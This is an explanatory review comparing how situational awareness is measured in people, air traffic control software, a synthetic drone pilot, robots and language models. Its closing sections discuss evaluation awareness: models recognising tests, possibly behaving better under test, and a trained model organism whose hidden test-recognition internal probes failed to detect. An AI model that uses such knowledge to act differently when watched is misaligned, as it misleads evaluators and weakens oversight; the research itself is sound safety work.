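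A successor project, AWARE, started in June 2024 and runs until the end of November 2026, according to its entry at the SESAR Joint Undertaking. Its researchers want the software to keep track of the controller as well as the traffic. CORDIS's *Achieving Human-Machine Collaboration with Artificial Situational Awareness*, a report on the first year, describes plans to infer a controller's intentions from their eye movements and use of the workstation. The software would then help with the controller's current task or take over an unrelated one. The first year went mainly into design and preparation, and data from people were not yet available. The University of Zagreb has since reported on an open day in Iceland where the team presented its main results, including simulations with people, but its report gives no figures.

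*Achieving Human-Machine Collaboration with Artificial Situational Awareness (AWARE)*, a project page from the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW), describes an assistant that will compare the controller's SA with its own. The team is also looking for ways to detect when a controller has lost SA. This makes the machine's picture the standard for the human one, although a disagreement between them shows only that one is wrong, not which one. If the software misses a conflict, as the AISA system did in 10 of 78 cases, a controller who is rightly watching those two aircraft may appear distracted.

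### A program in the pilot's seat

In the AISA experiments the software never did the controller's job, but a group in Arizona gave a program one of the three jobs in a drone crew. In the task, described in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016), three crew members at separate consoles fly a simulated drone on 40-minute missions to photograph targets on the ground. The navigator plans the route, the pilot controls heading, altitude and airspeed, and the photographer operates the camera. For each target, the navigator sends the pilot the details, the pilot and photographer agree on an altitude and speed, and the photographer tells the others when the picture is good.

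Like the simulated commander, the synthetic pilot ran on the ACT-R architecture, but it was a much larger program, with about 2,400 rules and a 58,000-word vocabulary. It could cope with misspelled and ungrammatical messages. Before the main experiment, the researchers had switched the crews from voice to text chat, partly because the program handled text better, though real command centres were also starting to use more text. All crews typed, so they worked under the same conditions, but the researchers had partly adapted the job to suit the program.

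The synthetic pilot first practised with simple scripted programs in the other two seats. Over 120 runs it scored 889, while human pilots in the later experiment averaged 767. This difference doesn't show that it was the better pilot, because the people had human partners, who, unlike scripted ones, can be slow or forget to send information. Cooke and colleagues expected the program to do better on its own than in a team, and predicted that it would time its messages badly and not adapt to different teammates. To compare the pilots as individuals, they would have had to test people with the scripted partners too.

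*Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) compared three kinds of crew, with ten crews of each kind. In the first, the program was the pilot. In the second, all three members were ordinary participants. In the third, the pilot was a highly trained member of the research staff who knew how to get information to the others at the right time. Each crew flew four missions with 11 to 13 targets, then a harder one with 20.

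Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2017), in *Team situation awareness within the context of human-autonomy teaming*, focused on the crews' awareness. The group measures this by introducing "roadblocks" during a mission, such as an unplanned target or a cut communication channel, rather than by asking questions about the situation. A crew scores 1 if it overcomes the roadblock and 0 if it doesn't. The score is based on a definition of team SA as noticing a change in time and correcting for it, with only the necessary members involved. This differs sharply from the overlap definition, under which a crew would improve its team SA by telling everybody.

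| Measure | Program as pilot | Ordinary participant as pilot | Trained researcher as pilot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall mission score | Same as ordinary crews | Same as crews with the program | Highest |
| Efficiency at targets | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
| Roadblocks overcome | Same as ordinary crews | Same as crews with the program | Most |
| Messages | More requests than offers of information | More offers than requests | More offers than requests |
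| Coordination over time | Very regular | Irregular | In between |

The efficiency score for a target started at 1,000 points. A crew lost a point for every second it spent within range of the target, and 200 for a bad or missed photograph. A good photograph after 90 seconds in range would therefore score 910. Crews with the program lost more efficiency points than ordinary crews, although they did equally well on the mission as a whole.

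"Same" in the table means that the researchers found no reliable difference. With ten crews of each kind, they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

### What changing the pilot can show

Replacing one crew member and keeping the rest of the job the same is a much cleaner design than AISA's. All crews had the same targets, consoles, kinds of roadblock and scoring. If crews with one kind of pilot do better, the pilot is probably the reason, and that conclusion doesn't require an agreed definition of awareness.

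However, the design measures the pilot's effect on the crew. Suppose the experimenters announce a new target to the navigator, who adds it to the route and sends the pilot the new heading. The crew scores 1, though the pilot only had to understand a heading. A crew could overcome many such roadblocks with a pilot who was unaware of them. The human members may also have made up for the program's weaknesses. Crews with the program had to ask for more of their information instead of receiving it unprompted, but they still dealt with about as many roadblocks as ordinary crews.

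The group could measure the pilot's awareness more directly by using roadblocks that only the pilot can notice. They could then check the chat log to see whether the pilot reported the problem, how soon, and to whom. Either a person or a program could take this test, and the score would not depend on how resourceful their partners were.

On roadblocks, the program did about as well as ordinary participants but worse than the researchers' own trained pilot. The gap between the two groups of human crews was larger than any the study could find between ordinary crews and the program's. So whether the synthetic pilot reached a "human" level depends on which people it is compared with.

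Another difficulty is that people behave differently when they think their teammate is a machine. In an earlier experiment from the same group, every pilot was a person, but in one condition the researchers told the navigator and photographer that the pilot was synthetic. Those crews planned less and made more suggestions than crews who knew the pilot was a person. They liked the pilot more and felt less workload, but they were less efficient at the targets.

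Their messages also followed a more regular pattern. The researchers noted who had sent a message in each minute of the mission, then calculated determinism, the share of the repetitions in this record that form part of longer repeated sequences. In two example crews, both high-performing, determinism was 46% for the one that knew the pilot was human and 77.6% for the one that did not. In crews who believed the pilot was synthetic, more predictable communication went with less efficient work at the targets.

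In the later experiment, the crews with the program as pilot were also inefficient at the targets and very regular. Some of that could therefore be due to what the human members believed about the pilot rather than to what the program did. Separating the two effects would take four conditions, in which the pilot is a person or a program and its partners believe it is one or the other. The two experiments together cover all of these except a program whose partners think it is a person. That condition was hard to arrange with the software of the time, because the program's messages would probably have given it away.

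In *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming*, Grimm and colleagues later analysed all-human and mixed crews with another measure, entropy, which is higher when a crew reorganises itself more. Entropy may help to explain why some crews cope with surprises. It is even further from a score for one member's SA, since a crew can reorganise because it has understood a change or because the change has confused it.

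In a further experiment the group studied failures of the machine teammate itself. A researcher secretly played the synthetic pilot, and each crew flew ten missions in two sessions, one or two weeks apart. The crews faced ordinary equipment failures, misbehaviour by the pilot, and simulated cyberattacks. Over time they overcame more of the equipment failures but fewer of the pilot's, and they did poorly against the attacks throughout. Perhaps they had come to trust the pilot and stopped checking it, or perhaps the later failures were harder to spot. The experiment had no all-human crews for comparison, so it cannot show whether people would have caught the same mistakes sooner in a teammate they believed to be human.

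## Scales made for machines alone

The AISA group also rated its software on a scale that involved no controllers. Such scales list functions that a machine should have, or combine the machine's readings into a score. They are easy to use because nobody has to recruit operators. But a rating doesn't show how the machine compares with people unless someone works out how a person would score on the same scale.

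### Seven conditions and six levels

The scale comes from *A framework of awareness for artificial subjects* (Jantsch and Tammemäe, 2014), a three-page conference paper about devices with very little power. Its example is a battery-powered patch that sticks to the body and monitors signals such as temperature and heart activity. The patch has to assess the wearer's state (healthy, ill, improving) and its own, such as whether it is still attached and has enough energy. Jantsch and Tammemäe wanted to know which techniques produce each feature of awareness, how each feature improves behaviour, and how to build it cheaply.

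Tukarić and colleagues set out the framework's seven conditions. The examples for the patch are invented.

| Condition | What it requires | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meaning | The system derives a property's value from measurements by a meaningful interpretation | Reads a sensor signal as a temperature of 39°C |
| Robustness | The interpretation is robust | Does not report a severe chill when it has merely fallen off |
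| Attribution | The system places the value on a scale of desirability | Treats 39°C as too high |
| Appropriateness | It reacts suitably | Alerts the wearer |
| History | It keeps a record of how the property changes, especially whether deviations grow or shrink | Stores the night's readings, which show a rising fever |
| Goals | It can assess how well it meets all its goals | Detects that it has lost the heart signal |
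| Goal history | It can assess whether its performance is getting better or worse | Detects that it loses the signal more often than last week |

The framework combines these conditions with further requirements to define six levels:

| Level | What the system needs |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | The first four conditions, and always the same reaction to the same input |
| 1 | The first four conditions, and an attempt to reduce the gap between a measured value and a target |
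| 2 | The first four conditions and the goal condition, for at least one property of itself and one of its environment; a regular assessment of itself as a whole; actions based on what it monitors, expects and aims for |
| 3 | Everything in level 2, and both history conditions |
| 4 | Everything in level 3, and a simulation of what its actions would do, which it can search for a better action |
| 5 | Self-awareness, and a distinction between itself, its environment and its peers |

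These levels do not correspond to Endsley's three. Explicit forecasting is her level 3, but it first appears at level 4 on this scale, one step above record-keeping. A device that keeps an excellent record of the past but makes no forecasts could therefore reach level 3 on this scale.

### How AISA reached the top level

Jantsch and Tammemäe gave no procedure for rating an existing system, so Tukarić and colleagues used the conditions as guidelines. They judged that AISA fully met six of the seven.

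The exception was robustness. AISA runs automatic checks on incoming data and reports where an error occurred and why. But its knowledge graph mixes standard concepts with ones the project defined, and the checks catch only some errors. A check of this kind might reject a missing altitude but accept a wrong one that looks plausible. Every level depends on robustness, so Tukarić and colleagues rated all levels from 0 to 5 as partially reached. They therefore call AISA "conditionally" a level 5 system and expect that better input checks could confirm the rating.

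The software meets some of the other conditions only on a generous reading. For appropriateness, Tukarić and colleagues count storing a value, or computing another value from it, as a reaction, which a spreadsheet would also satisfy. For the goal condition, they count the altitudes and speeds to which controllers have cleared aircraft as the software's goals, but these are instructions to pilots. If a pilot ignores one and the software reports it at once, the software has done its job even though the goal they assign to it is unmet.

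The rating also depends on what counts as part of the system. Tukarić and colleagues excluded the simulator and the controller. Level 1 requires the system to reduce deviations, and they credit AISA with this because its messages prompt the controller to act. But the controller, who is outside the system, then does the adapting. If the system included the controller, it would adapt, but the rating would belong to a person and a program together. They acknowledge that a future system might include controllers and raw data sources, which could change its level.

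The higher levels depend largely on the module that predicts conflicts. Level 2 requires an assessment of the whole system, and Tukarić and colleagues say AISA meets this requirement because it checks the module's inputs and outputs. At level 4 the module is also the simulation engine, because it can be run repeatedly with different values and the results can be searched for the best action. For level 5, the neighbouring air traffic providers count as peers because the knowledge graph contains exit altitudes agreed with them.

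The same module missed ten of the 78 conflicts in the comparison with controllers. These misses do not affect AISA's level 4 rating, because that level has no minimum accuracy.

For each requirement, Tukarić and colleagues rate the whole system by its best-performing part because, they argue, specialised parts are common in biology and technology. They acknowledge that much depends on interpretation, and write that clearer but stricter wording in the framework would exclude many automated systems, including AISA. They also think the details are best left to a system's creators, so the AISA group rated its own software. Several independent raters would have shown how much the level depends on who applies the scale.

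### "Still an unattainable goal"

The paper that conditionally puts AISA at the top of the scale also calls human-level SA in an AI system unattainable for now. The two statements are consistent because the top level isn't based on what people can do. A level 5 system could be far less aware than a human controller, or more aware in some respects.

Tukarić and colleagues write that AI systems cannot mimic human neural functions or the cooperation between sub-systems that characterizes the brain. Their source, a 2020 article on the website of the electronic parts distributor Mouser Electronics, is weak support for a claim about what is attainable. The point about neural functions also fits badly with Endsley's definition, which they adopt, because it concerns what an operator knows, not how the operator knows it.

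The point about cooperation is more relevant, because a system whose parts exchange information poorly may well understand less. Tukarić and colleagues say that AISA's parts were not fully integrated. But they base their rating on the best part for each requirement, so it cannot measure cooperation, one of the two things they believe machines lack.

### The conditions applied to a controller

Tukarić and colleagues did not rate a person. What follows is a thought experiment about an ordinary air traffic controller.

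Several conditions fit human controllers well. When a controller reads an altitude from the display, knows that it differs from the cleared one and tells the pilot, the controller meets the conditions of meaning, attribution and appropriateness. Even goal history has a human counterpart in controllers who notice that they are "losing the picture".

Robustness is harder to establish because a controller with a mistaken expectation can misread correct data, like the one who kept waiting for an airliner to descend. Nobody could guarantee that this won't happen, so by the standard used for AISA, the controller also reaches every level only conditionally.

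The history condition fits people worst. AISA stores the complete traffic picture at every time step, so an engineer can look up any aircraft's altitude at any recorded moment. A controller may remember that an aircraft has been climbing slowly but not its exact altitude four minutes ago, which there is little reason to remember. Players in the water plant experiment struggled to recall even the plant's current state once the display was covered.

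On a strict reading, the controller cannot get past level 2 unless the border includes a workstation that records the traffic. On a looser reading, a good controller gets past level 2 because it only has to detect whether the deviations that matter are growing or shrinking.

Yet controllers can easily do most of what levels 4 and 5 add. They can imagine what will happen if one aircraft turns, and they can distinguish their own job from the pilot's and from that of the colleague in the next sector. On the strict reading, they have most of the abilities at the top of the scale but fail in the middle. They also fail level 0's special requirement, because people do not always react the same way to the same input. The order of the levels may make sense for someone adding functions to a small device, but it does not rank people from less to more aware.

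Anyone rating both a person and a machine must also interpret the conditions the same way for both. The novice who understands the traffic but does not know what to do fails the appropriateness condition if it requires a helpful reaction, but passes by remembering if storing a value is enough, as it was for AISA.

### A robot's score for its surroundings

Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Semantics-based Situational Awareness during Mobile Robot Deployments*, propose a single number for robots that search disaster sites. It combines four indicators, each scaled from 0 to 1:

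- Laser noise, which can interfere with the robot's navigation.
- Risk, based on the hazard signs that the camera recognises. Each sign counts for more if the hazard is serious for a robot, and its weight falls with the square of the distance.
- Signs of human activity, based on belongings such as phones and keys. Objects that people carry on their bodies count for more, as do objects at similar distances from the robot.
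- Radiation, measured as a gamma dose rate.

The formula multiplies each indicator *S* by a weight that grows with it, then adds up the results:

*R* = sum of *S* × e^(*S*/0.99)

In an invented example, risk is 0.8, human activity 0.4, laser noise 0.1 and radiation 0. They contribute about 1.8, 0.6, 0.1 and 0 to a total of 2.5. Risk makes up 72% of this total, compared with 62% if the four values were added unchanged. An S-shaped curve then converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, and a weighted average over the last five seconds smooths out false detections.

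The conversion loses a lot of information. With the published settings, a single risk of 0.8 gives a score above 0.99, so one strong hazard scores almost the same as four. A site where every indicator is zero scores 0.38, which suggests an error in the printed formula. Moving the curve's midpoint to a more plausible value would fix the score for the empty site, but high scores would still be too close together.

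Ruan and colleagues tested the score on a Jackal, a small wheeled robot, which followed a preset route through a mock disaster site. In the first experiment, the robot encountered one strong indicator at a time, with ten runs at each of three intensities, and the score rose each time the robot reached one. In the second, it encountered 12 combinations of two or three indicators, with five runs for each. The rank correlations between the separate indicators and the overall score ranged from 0.22 to almost 1.

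The robot calculates the score from the indicators, so these correlations mainly confirm that the score changes when the indicators do. They do not show that the robot was right about the site. Ruan and colleagues knew of no earlier baseline or dataset to compare with, and they did not ask people to judge the same scenes.

Unlike a measure of SA, this score could not distinguish losing sight of a hazard from leaving it behind. In the first experiment, the robot turned briefly towards a black curtain and the last hazard sign left its camera's view. The readings dipped for several seconds, although the hazard was still there. A SAGAT query about hazards at that moment would have tested whether the robot still had information about the sign.

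It would not be sensible to score a person this way, because someone who carried the robot's sensors along the same route would get the same number whether they noticed everything or nothing. Ruan and colleagues cite Hooey and colleagues' pilot model as an example of weighting the elements of a situation, but that model divides what the pilot knows by what the pilot ought to know, and the robot's score has no such denominator.

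An experimenter could compare a robot with a rescue worker by placing a known set of signs and belongings, asking both to report what they find, and checking the reports against the list. The test would have to leave out laser noise and radiation, because people cannot sense them unaided. This would be a fairer comparison, but it would be a new test. The existing score is meant to flag scenes complicated enough to need an operator's attention.

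### Checklists and profiles

*Governing the Transition to Action* (Hildebrandt, 2026) lists ten requirements for "artificial situation awareness" in systems built on language models. The first three are Endsley's levels in engineering terms. Others include tracking the operator's workload and attention, resolving disagreements between software agents, and monitoring the system's own reliability.

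Hildebrandt rates three kinds of design on how well they could, in principle, meet the ten requirements. Neither a language model alone nor one that retrieves documents fully meets any of them. He rates a set of cooperating agents with a knowledge graph as "supported" on all ten, including self-monitoring, although he calls it the hardest requirement and connects it with unsolved research problems. He describes the requirements as "proposed rather than validated".

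People would do badly on two of them: access to operational history over periods from seconds to weeks, and a complete record of how each conclusion follows from the data. Hildebrandt explains that these needs arise when a computer maintains SA instead of a mind. AISA would also fall short because it did not track its operator's attention or workload, even though it is conditionally at the top of the other scale.

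Scales for machines can give conflicting results for much simpler devices. An ordinary thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with a target and acts to close the gap, so it seems to qualify for level 1 of Jantsch and Tammemäe's scale, provided its readings are robust. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, hold that a thermostat is not aware, because it cannot adapt its response or combine the temperature with other information. *Awareness in robotics* (2024) points out that no common framework exists for discussing levels of awareness across domains.

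Meertens and colleagues propose replacing the single scale of levels with a profile of five dimensions: awareness of space, of time, of the system's own body, of its own processing, and of the actions open to it. A profile suits the controller better because it can record both a poor memory for past altitudes and a good sense of what to do next. Testers would adapt the tasks to each system but measure the same abilities, as biologists do when they compare species. But Meertens and colleagues don't specify the tasks or the scoring, and their profiles are hypothetical. They consider comparisons with people and other animals the hardest kind.

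They also cite evidence that more awareness is not always better. In a simulated warehouse task, researchers varied the precision of a robot swarm's information about where boxes were, and whether the robots could only detect their own faults or also diagnose them. The swarm with the most precise information and the ability to diagnose faults was not the most efficient. A machine that ranks higher on a checklist may therefore not be a better one.

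### What a scale without human data can settle

These scales can help developers improve a machine. From the rating of AISA, its developers could see, without any human scores, that its input checks were the first thing to strengthen. Developers could also compare two versions of one system, provided they kept the same border and interpreted each condition the same way.

Neither "level 5" nor "supported" on all ten requirements shows how a machine compares with a person, because the human data are missing. A comparison may still be possible. Raters who had built none of the systems could apply the same conditions to several controllers and several programs, and report how often the raters agreed with each other.

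Even then, the result might not be very informative. Most of the conditions require only that a function be present and set no standard for how well it works. An expert and a trainee both read altitudes, know which ones are wrong and imagine what will happen next, so they would probably reach the same level. Queries about the traffic could reveal a large difference between them, and human factors researchers developed the concept of SA to explain differences of that kind.

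## Tests of language models

Language model tests are easier to give to people than a checklist of machine functions, because anyone who can read a question can try to answer it. Some of these tests concern an external situation, such as a battlefield, and their questions resemble SAGAT queries. Others concern the model's own circumstances, including what it is and whether someone is testing it. People can take a battlefield test unchanged, but if a person is asked "are you in deployment?", meaning in use with real users, the question is about that person and no longer about a model.

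### Questions about an external situation

SA-Bench, which Tang and colleagues published in 2024, tests models at all three of Endsley's levels, according to *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs*. *AI Awareness* lists it among the tests with a human baseline, but doesn't give the human score or any model's score.

*WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports both human and model scores. One part of the benchmark, MM-SA-Bench, has 424 multiple-choice questions about wargame battles, taken from replays on MiaoSuan, a Chinese platform where people and AI programs compete. About 150 volunteers took part in the wider study, and the researchers tested four models that accept images as well as text. The table gives the percentage scores.

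| Category | People | Doubao-v1 | Qwen-VL-Max | GLM-4V | Qwen-VL-Plus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terrain and conditions | 72.1 | 57.9 | 43.8 | 23.3 | 45.4 |
| Identity of units | 81.9 | 59.3 | 65.3 | 27.8 | 45.4 |
| Positions of units relative to each other | 80.1 | 71.3 | 43.7 | 29.4 | 14.7 |
| Positions of units relative to key points | 80.9 | 69.2 | 69.2 | 15.0 | 23.7 |
| Comparison of forces | 78.5 | 62.2 | 29.2 | 29.2 | 20.8 |
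| Analysis of the whole situation | 85.9 | 29.2 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 8.3 |
| Overall | 79.9 | 58.2 | 44.0 | 27.0 | 26.4 |

The first two categories are close to Endsley's level 1, and the other four mostly concern level 2. None is explicitly about forecasting, so the overall score is weak evidence of ability at level 3.

People scored highest on analysing the whole situation, which was the lowest-scoring category for three of the four models. The overall score is a plain average of the six categories, so a model could match people's by reading the map very well while understanding the battle poorly.

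The situation analysis category also seems to have had only 24 questions, since all four models' percentages are multiples of one twenty-fourth. The models would then have got nine, seven, three and two questions right. The gap between the best of these scores and the human 85.9% is too large to be luck, but GLM-4V leads Doubao-v1 by only two questions. If each question had four options, a model that guessed would get nine or more right about one time in eight.

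Yin and colleagues recruited volunteers at three levels of skill, from beginners who knew some game theory to military instructors and players who compete nationally. The volunteers' figure of 79.9 combines all three levels, so it depends on how many people at each level took the test. The models it is compared with date from 2025 or earlier, so the comparison cannot show whether current models still trail people, or by how much.

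A newer test with a newer model also found a gap. *Learning Situated Awareness in the Real World*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, introduces a benchmark of more than 2,000 questions about 786 videos that people recorded with camera glasses. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 31.97% below people, presumably in percentage points. According to the preprint, *SAW-Bench* (2026), the tasks include working out where the wearer is, what shape their route had and how to go back. These tasks test awareness of one's own position in a space, while an air traffic controller's situational awareness depends more on what aircraft are about to do.

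### What a fixed question leaves out

In a MiaoSuan battle, which can last up to 2,880 steps, a player has to decide what to look at and notice when old information no longer holds. A person or model taking MM-SA-Bench is given a moment that someone else has selected. The test resembles SAGAT, except that the display stays in view and the test taker hasn't been working on the task before the freeze. The volunteers faced the same restriction, so their scores can still be compared with the models'. But both sets of scores measure how well the test taker reads a situation, not how well they keep track of it as it changes, which an operator also has to do.

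A text prompt can remove even more of the work. Suppose an experimenter describes the two airliners on crossing routes and asks a language model whether they will conflict. The sector might contain 25 aircraft, but the experimenter has already picked out the two that matter. If the prompt describes all 25, the model must find the pair itself, but it still doesn't have to remember to check again three minutes later, after one has begun to climb.

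*LLM-SAP* (Wang and Zhong, 2023) tested models on 24 dangerous scenes in the home, such as a toddler reaching for a hot pot. The models worked from descriptions written by GPT-4V, a model that accepts images, so they did not perceive the scenes themselves. If GPT-4V left out the pot's handle sticking out over the edge of the stove, the models under test could not know about it.

The models then had to write a plan for a household robot, using a set of 56 actions. Judges scored each plan on qualities such as safety and coverage, and Wang and Zhong converted the scores to ranks, with 1 as the best. GPT-4's average rank improved from 2.04 to 1.21 when the prompt told it to consider what everyone in the scene needed and how things might develop. (The method as they describe it compares two models at a time, so no average could be worse than 2. The 2.04 probably comes from ranking a larger group.)

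The prompt may have improved the plans by leading GPT-4 to understand the danger, or by leading it to use what it already understood. Endsley distinguishes understanding from its use, but a score for the finished plan combines them. Asking GPT-4 a few questions before the planning stage, such as "what is the child about to touch?", would have tested its understanding separately.

Tests that use video include the passage of time, but they don't test how a model searches for information, because the person wearing the camera glasses chose where to look. An experimenter could test this too by letting a model request radar data on one aircraft at a time while the traffic kept moving. The model would have to decide which aircraft to check and how often, as an air traffic controller does. The test would also show whether the model looked for a conflict that nobody had asked about.

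### Questions about the model itself

The Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), by Laine and colleagues (2024), is mainly about the model being tested. According to *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs*, it has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories. Some are about facts such as the model's name, how developers trained it and how many parameters (adjustable internal numbers) it has. *AI Awareness* reports that the best performers on these facts, such as Claude 3 Opus, reached only about two-thirds of the maximum score.

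A person has no parameters, so a volunteer asked how many they have could estimate the model's number or pretend to be the model. Either way, the score would not measure what the volunteer knows about themselves. Questions about the volunteer's own height and employer would measure that, but nearly everyone would score 100%, which would not show whether two-thirds is a good score for a model.

Some self-directed questions work for both people and language models. *AI Awareness* describes studies of whether test takers recognise the limits of their knowledge when faced with ambiguous or unanswerable questions. GPT-4 was right 75.5% of the time and people 84.9%. The comparison is possible because both have limits to what they know. But if nobody could answer a question, a test taker can correctly call it unanswerable by judging the question alone, without examining their own knowledge.

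The question of whether one is being tested is less suited to comparing people with language models than it first seems, because a controller usually knows the answer from having walked into the simulator building. A shop assistant who suspects that a customer is a secret inspector is closer to a model's situation. The shop assistant has to work from cues, such as oddly thorough questions about the returns policy, and may behave differently as a result.

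A researcher could not give a shop assistant and a language model the same test item, because the correct answer to "is this a test?" depends on who is answering. If a volunteer reads a prompt that a developer wrote to test a chatbot, and is asked whether they are in a test, the true answer is that they are in a study, which they already know. The researcher has to ask whether the chatbot was in a test, and then the volunteer is judging the chatbot's situation instead of their own. Two people who work in different shops could take the same kind of test, because a suspicious customer means much the same to both.

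### Sorting transcripts into tests and real use

Many researchers study evaluation awareness by showing a model finished transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asking it which are which. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), took its real transcripts from the institute's staff, who use the coding assistant Claude Code at work. Because these transcripts include both real tasks and a real working environment, the researchers can find out whether a model recognizes a test by its task or by its environment. A model might notice that nobody would need such a task done, or that the surrounding files look artificial.

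In one version, the model gets a transcript of each kind in the same message, in random order, and has to pick out the test. Guessing would be right half the time. The format also helps the model because it can compare the two transcripts, while a model in ordinary use has only one conversation.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) gave 12 models the sorting task. The average probability that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview assigned to "test" was above 0.83 for transcripts from some of the benchmarks. This alone is weak evidence that they can tell tests from real use, because a model that called everything a test would score even higher. The count of lapses in the AISA experiment had the same weakness. *EvalDetectBench* also reports AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a random test transcript than to a random real one. A model that guesses, or calls everything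 a test, gets 0.5. The leading models scored well above 0.5.

Their answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. Asked about the motivation behind transcripts from two benchmarks, one built from software problems and one from professional tasks, GPT-5.4 put the probability of a test between 0.00 and 0.05. Asked about the origin of the same transcripts, it put the probability above 0.89. Both answers may be reasonable, because a benchmark can contain a bug that a programmer really needed to fix, so the task can look like real work and still have reached the model through a test. But this means no single figure measures how well GPT-5.4 recognises tests, and a person's figure would presumably depend on the question too.

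The models' judgments also differed on transcripts that combined a realistic task with explicit signs of a test. GPT-5.4 more often based its judgment on the task, while Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro more often based theirs on the signs. The judgments differed partly over what counts as a test, and two people might well differ in the same way.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) compared how well people and models could identify tests of language models from transcripts. People did better, with an AUROC of 0.92 against 0.83 for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, though later models may have caught up. The summary table in *AI Awareness* leaves out the human baseline.

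But neither score shows awareness of one's own situation. The model reads a transcript of a finished interaction, which may have involved a different model. Researchers are testing the model as it reads, and would be even if every transcript came from real use. A model probably has to be able to recognise tests in transcripts in order to recognise that it is being tested itself. But it must also connect what it knows about tests to its own case, and the man who does not know that he is Brad Pitt fails to make this kind of connection.

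### The claim that models approach expert performance

*AI Awareness* says that models do well on tests of situational awareness and "increasingly approach expert human performance". Its example is Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, and it cites the benchmarks SA-Bench, LLM-SAP and SAD.

LLM-SAP cannot support the claim because its main results include no score for a human planner, and the review's own summary table marks the study as having no human baseline. Wang and Zhong tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 in their main experiments. People did write the plans used as the first standard of comparison, and experts ranked the plans that models produced. The closest thing to a human-level result comes from using GPT-4 and Claude 2 as judges, which tests how well they judge plans rather than how well they understand a kitchen. They agreed with the experts' choice between two plans 75.7% of the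 time, compared with 50% expected by chance, and did considerably worse when they had to rank four or more.

The same table lists SAD as having a human baseline but not focusing on situational awareness. Elsewhere, the review cites Claude 3 Opus's score of two-thirds on questions about itself as a sign of limited ability. A human score on such questions has the problem already described, that the person is not answering about themselves.

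SA-Bench is the only one of the three that the review marks as both focused on situational awareness and compared with people. Models may well have scored close to people on it, but the review gives no figures and does not explain what made those people experts. It also does not show how the gap changed from one model to the next, which is needed to justify the word "increasingly". The review supports the claim only with a citation, and a few lines later it calls for tighter human reference points.

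The wargame and video results count against the review's claim but don't refute it, because both tests depend on images and the review covers only models without tools or image input. A model could be close to people on written scenarios and well behind them on pictures of a battlefield. It is also quite possible that models have passed the human scores on SA-Bench since 2024, in which case the claim would now understate their ability.

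### Awareness that a model does not state

The tests described so far ask the model a question, but developers mostly want to know whether it recognises a test without being asked, since safety results are misleading if the model behaves better under test. The usual method is to search the model's answers or its reasoning trace (the text it writes while working towards an answer) for remarks about being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* uses a language model to scan for such remarks, and people then review the transcripts it flags. The reviewers can catch false alarms, but not remarks that the scanner missed or cases where the model recognised the test but didn't write that down.

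There is some evidence that the second case is common. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite AISI's results for two versions of Claude:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being tested without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

Counting only the spontaneous remarks would have suggested that the newer model was less aware, so Donnelly and colleagues treat the rate of such remarks as a lower bound. Another possible explanation for the figures is that Opus 4.6 is simply more inclined to answer "yes, a test" when asked. Ruling that out would require asking it the same question after real conversations.

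People sometimes take part in this work as judges. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), human annotators read 65 transcripts from various models and rated how aware the models seemed of being tested. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.53 over 16 transcripts of the original tests and 0.20 over nine from tests that the researchers had tried to make more realistic. The drop suggests that the changes worked, though the samples are small and the raters could judge only what appeared in the transcripts. These ratings are human judgements of a model, not human scores on the model's test.

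A more direct approach is to detect from a model's internal states, the numbers it computes while processing text, whether it recognises a test. Researchers have several techniques for this, but checking them requires knowing when the model recognised a test, which nobody knows. Donnelly and colleagues tried to solve this problem by training a model to reveal when it recognises a test.

Researchers generated about 164,000 fictional documents about a company whose models add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Training an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on these documents taught it to do the same. Further training discouraged it from discussing tests in its reasoning but kept the sign in its answers. A model with a deliberately induced property like this is called a model organism, by analogy with laboratory mice.

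They then applied three families of techniques to the model's internal states to predict when the sign would appear. One was the linear probe, a simple formula that classifies its internal numbers. None of the techniques predicted the sign reliably, even though Donnelly and colleagues consider this an easy case because the model relied on fairly obvious cues.

How much this counts against the techniques depends on what the sign means. When the prompt identified the model as one of the fictional company's, the model added the sign to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and to 14.8% on a collection of real users' conversations. On HarmBench, a safety test made up of harmful requests, it added the sign only 5% of the time, but the rate rose to 94.3% when the prompt stated that this was an evaluation. Without that statement, the model seems to have used the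 sign mostly for questions that look like an exam. If the sign means "this is an exam question" rather than "someone is testing me", a probe for the second could work correctly and fail to predict the sign. Even so, the negative result is a good reason not to rely on internal readings yet.

Tests for people also miss unstated knowledge. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* mentions blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual part of the brain respond correctly to objects they say they cannot see. Ordinary operators may have milder forms of this. *AI Awareness* cites Leo Gugerty's 1997 article on drivers' situational awareness, which distinguishes explicit from implicit knowledge of where things are. In a hypothetical example, a driver in a simulator leaves room for a car behind and to the left but can't place it on a diagram when the experimenter freezes the scene. SAGAT would score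 the driver as unaware of the car.

An experimenter could find out whether the driver registered the car by removing it from half of the runs. If the driver steers differently without it, the driver had registered it in some way. Researchers can test a model the same way, without asking it anything, by removing the detail that reveals a test and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

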